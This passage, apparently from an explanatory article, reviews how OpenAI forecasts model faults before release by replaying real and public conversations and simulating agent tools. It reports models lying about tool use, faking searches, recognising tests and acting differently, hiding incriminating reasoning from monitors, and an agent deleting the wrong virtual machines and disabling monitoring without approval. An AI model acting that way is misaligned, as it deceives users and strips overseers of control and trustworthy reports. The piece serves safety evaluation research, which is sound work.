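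The forecasts were fairly close to the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were much larger. A typical forecast for a fault with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would therefore be about 7 or 15.

### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues had also expected the simulation to beat the much simpler method of assuming that each fault will be as common in the new model as in the old one, but overall it didn't. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 faults, though its average score was no better.

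The simulation did better when a rate changed by at least 1.5 times, winning for eight faults out of 11. For the more stable faults it won for only three out of nine. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
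| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. A forecast that assumed no change could not have warned of this. But the simulation missed a large rise in emotional reliance and badly underestimated calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation suggested that this fault would almost disappear, but its real rate was 21 times higher than predicted.

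The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they looked at the results, so they could not have adjusted the new forecasts to fit. But OpenAI could have used only the March forecasts in deciding whether to launch, and those did not clearly beat either the hard prompts or the assumption of no change.

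Williams and colleagues later corrected two mistakes in the comparison, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. The simulation still predicted rates better than the hard prompts did, but the researchers acknowledge that a result corrected in this way cannot count as confirmation.

### Separating two causes of error

A forecast can be wrong because the test set-up differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change after the launch. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the test set-up on its own conversations from after its launch. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference between the simulated rate and the real one came from the set-up. They then ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations in the same set-up, where only a change in the conversations could make the results differ from the first simulation.

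Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000. A simulation that uses the new model's own conversations gives 10, so the set-up makes the estimate too low by a factor of 3. Using the old model's conversations instead raises the estimate to 12, or by a factor of 1.2. The two errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 2.5.

In the real experiment, the set-up caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this.

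This is encouraging, because a company can improve its software more easily than it can predict its users. But people probably used GPT-5.4 in much the same way as GPT-5.2. A model with very different abilities could change people's conversations far more.

Failure rates also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI's adjustments to the live system may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues had sampled old conversations from a long period, and they now think the most recent ones would probably give better forecasts.

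### Faults that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking is also the best example of the method finding a new fault. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have caught it before that model's launch. But it is only one fault, and a fairly common one, so it is limited evidence that the search would catch others.

The search found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers conclude that any new kind occurred at most about once in 35,000 replies. This assumes the search catches every fault that appears at least ten times in the sample of roughly 700,000 replies.

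OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and bad answers about mental health in 0.02%, down from 0.03%. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the overall risk. It also used a loose statistical test and did not correct for the number of faults tested, so about one in ten faults whose rate had not changed would appear to have changed.

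In the same system card, OpenAI admits that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. The main attraction of a forecast is that people can compare it with what happens, so a company that keeps improving its method should keep a copy of the old one until it has made the comparison. OpenAI says it will prioritise making such comparisons possible in future.

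### Why real conversations look less like a test

A dangerous model can look safe if it recognizes that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for the grading program during a test and reason about what it will reward. When researchers reduced a model's awareness of being tested, it did more covert harm, and it behaved better when they increased that awareness.

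Conventional tests contain obvious clues that they are tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". A conversation about splitting a restaurant bill has few such clues. Williams and colleagues measured the difference with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to guess whether a conversation was a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any mention of how people would grade or monitor it.

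| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy guesses that it is a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8%, in alignment tests only | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate |
| Reasoning considers grading or monitoring | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate |

Even real conversations sometimes looked like tests, often because a user was trying out the chatbot or wanted help with schoolwork. One reply to a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors also make a model suspect it is being tested, in real use as well as in simulation. If a model is equally suspicious in both settings, the test can still show how it behaves in real use.

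The first row of the table is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on the model writing that it may be in a test. But GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

A realistic conversation also gives a model little opportunity to do serious harm. A model's answers about currency, for example, reveal almost nothing about whether it would sabotage its developer. Igor Ivanov, an independent researcher, has tried to build realistic tests that do provide such an opportunity. They test for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, and he reports making them indistinguishable from production traffic.

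### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that can read files, change programs or contact websites, because those files and websites may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an untested agent access to live files and websites could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict, as OpenAI learned when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

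Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools. If the agent asked to open a file, for example, this model wrote what the computer would probably have returned. They gave it four kinds of help:

- the record of what had happened in the original session;
- a copy of the program's code from the time of the session, in which it could run some commands for real;
- a searchable collection of earlier requests to tools and the results;
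- access to network services that let it read information but not change anything.

A test of this method drew on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used GPT-5.4 in Codex, the company's coding tool. An AI judge was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The misbehaviour rates in a simulation of GPT-5.4 were also similar to the real ones.

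The researchers chose sessions for which they had the complete code, which made the test relatively favourable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated sessions fooled the judge only 42% of the time, perhaps partly because the newer model was also a better judge.

The simulation then predicted that, compared with GPT-5.5, Sol would more often take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored real use by employees. In one case, a user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol could not find them, so it ran its destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

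This is good evidence that the method can predict a change in an agent's behaviour. It is less clear how much the prediction affects a launch. OpenAI released Sol after judging that serious cases were still rare, and told users to supervise it. In an earlier simulation, GPT-5.5 had also been more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, acknowledged that a more active agent has more chances to misbehave, but thought the result still counted as backsliding because OpenAI had chosen the test.

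OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more favourable forecast for Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 employee tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having an AI monitor read the model's written reasoning, and the card also reports that Astra is better at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

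Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra also did much better in tests that examined its actions, so the improvement is probably real, though perhaps smaller than 53%. Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, who co-wrote the paper, have publicly said they are deeply concerned that Astra has become harder to monitor, according to Forkast.

### A version that outsiders can run

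Outsiders can't normally read ChatGPT users' conversations, but they can use public collections such as WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Researchers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats without names.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations to recent OpenAI models and compared the results with real failure rates. There was little reason to expect this to work, because the conversations were two to three years old, most were very short, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

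The forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from OpenAI's private records, but they still had some value. In the main paper's comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have more of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at close to the real rate.

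The public version was much less accurate for agent-related faults, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Its errors for these were about 37 times as large as for other faults. People in 2023 mostly used chatbots to chat, so their conversations contain few long agent tasks.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold. But the grader became much worse at detecting when a model had concealed its uncertainty, which is hard to judge from the answer alone.

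A public collection also lets people compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models were also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

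That is surprisingly close agreement for such different tests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may measure a general aspect of a model's safety, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults rather than the rare, serious ones it was built to find. They also note that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Switching to another OpenAI judge hardly changed the order.

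No outside group seems to have repeated OpenAI's main experiment, which requires access to private conversations and the real failure rates. The closest parallel is at the Brazilian bank Nubank, which simulates customer-service conversations before releasing new agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank could run 100 conversations in under ten minutes and that the simulations caught agents failing to use their tools properly. Nubank replaced any tool that could change something with an imitation, so it could not test what the agents would do to its real systems. It still checks the results with live customers before deciding on a full release.

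Outsiders working inside the company can also provide independent evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on-site work by Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If such groups could also choose the conversations for a simulation and check the forecasts afterwards, the public would not have to rely only on OpenAI's account of its method.

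### What old conversations leave out

The simulation tests one reply at a time. In a real conversation, the user responds to that reply, and each answer can make the next one worse. Bing Chat's argument about *Avatar* developed this way, and a test of one reply might have caught the false date but not the hostility that followed. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their estimates when they simulated several turns, but those experiments were preliminary. An average over ordinary chats could also easily hide a problem that develops only in very long ones.

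The sample also leaves out many users. For the ChatGPT experiments, OpenAI excluded Enterprise customers, developers using its API, employees, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. It used only chats from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. Someone with an embarrassing medical question may be more likely to refuse permission or use a Temporary Chat, so the forecast could miss faults in these sensitive conversations.

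OpenAI can't fix this by including everyone, because people have good reasons to keep such conversations private. The company automatically removes account details and identifying information before replaying a chat, and it publishes only overall results. But automatic removal can miss details that would identify someone to a friend or colleague. Users who allowed their data to improve ChatGPT may also not realise that an unreleased model could be answering their old messages.

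Old conversations show little about how people will use a new feature. If a chatbot gains the ability to make payments, its past records contain no requests from users who know about that ability. The records also can't include attacks invented after they were collected. Older attacks may be too rare to appear, and OpenAI says the method can't measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The company therefore still uses red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare but severe dangers.

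The method also favours companies that already have many users. OpenAI can replay conversations from hundreds of millions of people, while a new company has none to replay. OpenAI had much the same problem before it launched ChatGPT. If governments required forecasts like these before a release, new companies could find it harder to compete.

A new company can start with WildChat, but the collection is getting older and contains few examples of agents at work. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to help build newer public collections with users' consent and check them against their own private records. Companies may need persuading, because this would help their rivals as well as outside researchers.
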